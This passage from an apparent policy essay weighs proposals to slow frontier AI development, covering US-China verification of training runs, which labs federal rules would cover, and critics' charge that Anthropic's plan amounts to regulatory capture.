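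None of the Chinese labs signed it either. The US and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit what anyone trains. Amodei wants the US to seek cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict chip exports to China, and he opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might get powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks people have asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than they have shown it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These are good questions for anyone who cites China as a reason to start a larger run, because a lead of a few months may not be worth much added risk.

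An agreement with China would also need inspections. Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a country or company would have a strong incentive to cheat, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Larger runs are harder to hide. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days needs over 600,000 H100s, which would be hard to conceal from anyone monitoring power supplies. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training needed the equivalent of 2,000 chips for eight weeks, and those would fit in an ordinary data centre.

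The 29 neolabs are mostly outside as well. Lehane wants federal rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems, not start-ups that are nowhere near the frontier. Safe Superintelligence is well resourced, with $8 billion, but it has released no model, so outsiders can't tell whether it is near the frontier. A rule based on the abilities of released models would miss the company unless the rule also counted planned compute.

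Some critics think even a law that covered everyone on Amodei's terms would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Thezvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they are strong enough. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily write risk assessments that technically complied with a law, and he notes that neither Anthropic's embedded evaluators nor OpenAI's have received all the access they were promised.

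### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that suit them. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) quotes his earlier accusation that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". More recently, he has argued that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and tests, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

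Sacks also dislikes the idea of a public body that approves models. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compared one such plan to the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that China would win while US models waited in line. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair, because an agency that can block training could use that power for political ends, and Amodei would need to say who could overrule it.

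Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want strict rules. It sells only closed models, and Masnick accuses it of trying to ban whatever makes open models useful. It raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record, eleven days before the November essay.

The companies reply that the rules would leave small firms alone. If Congress followed Lehane's advice and covered only a handful of rich labs, the makers of small custom models that Sacks mentions would have nothing to pay. Amodei also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm they cause and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. An incumbent seeking protection would not usually ask for either. Ojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, adds that Amodei made the same case for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, so he didn't invent it to protect a lead.

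Sacks's argument is stronger for a new lab that wants to reach the frontier. A rule based on capability begins to apply just as such a lab becomes a serious competitor, whereas the established labs grew large without it. Monitoring and two pauses like OpenAI's would add about a third to the cost of the example lab's $280 million run, while an incumbent can spread similar costs over far more revenue. So the rules would keep some newcomers out. But a lab that can afford the run and not the precautions is the kind it is most important to keep out. Sacks also said in 2025 that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, though he thought companies were exaggerating it.

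The limits that Altman and Brockman propose could even help newcomers. If nobody may go beyond a certain level until the safeguards exist, the leaders have to wait at that level and others can catch up. Established labs would still benefit as a group if the safeguards were so expensive that few others could go further.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but if they were reacting to the essay, they evidently didn't think a six-week delay would do the company much harm. That makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than Amodei suggests. A better test may come in January, if Anthropic's security work is unfinished and a rival has moved ahead.
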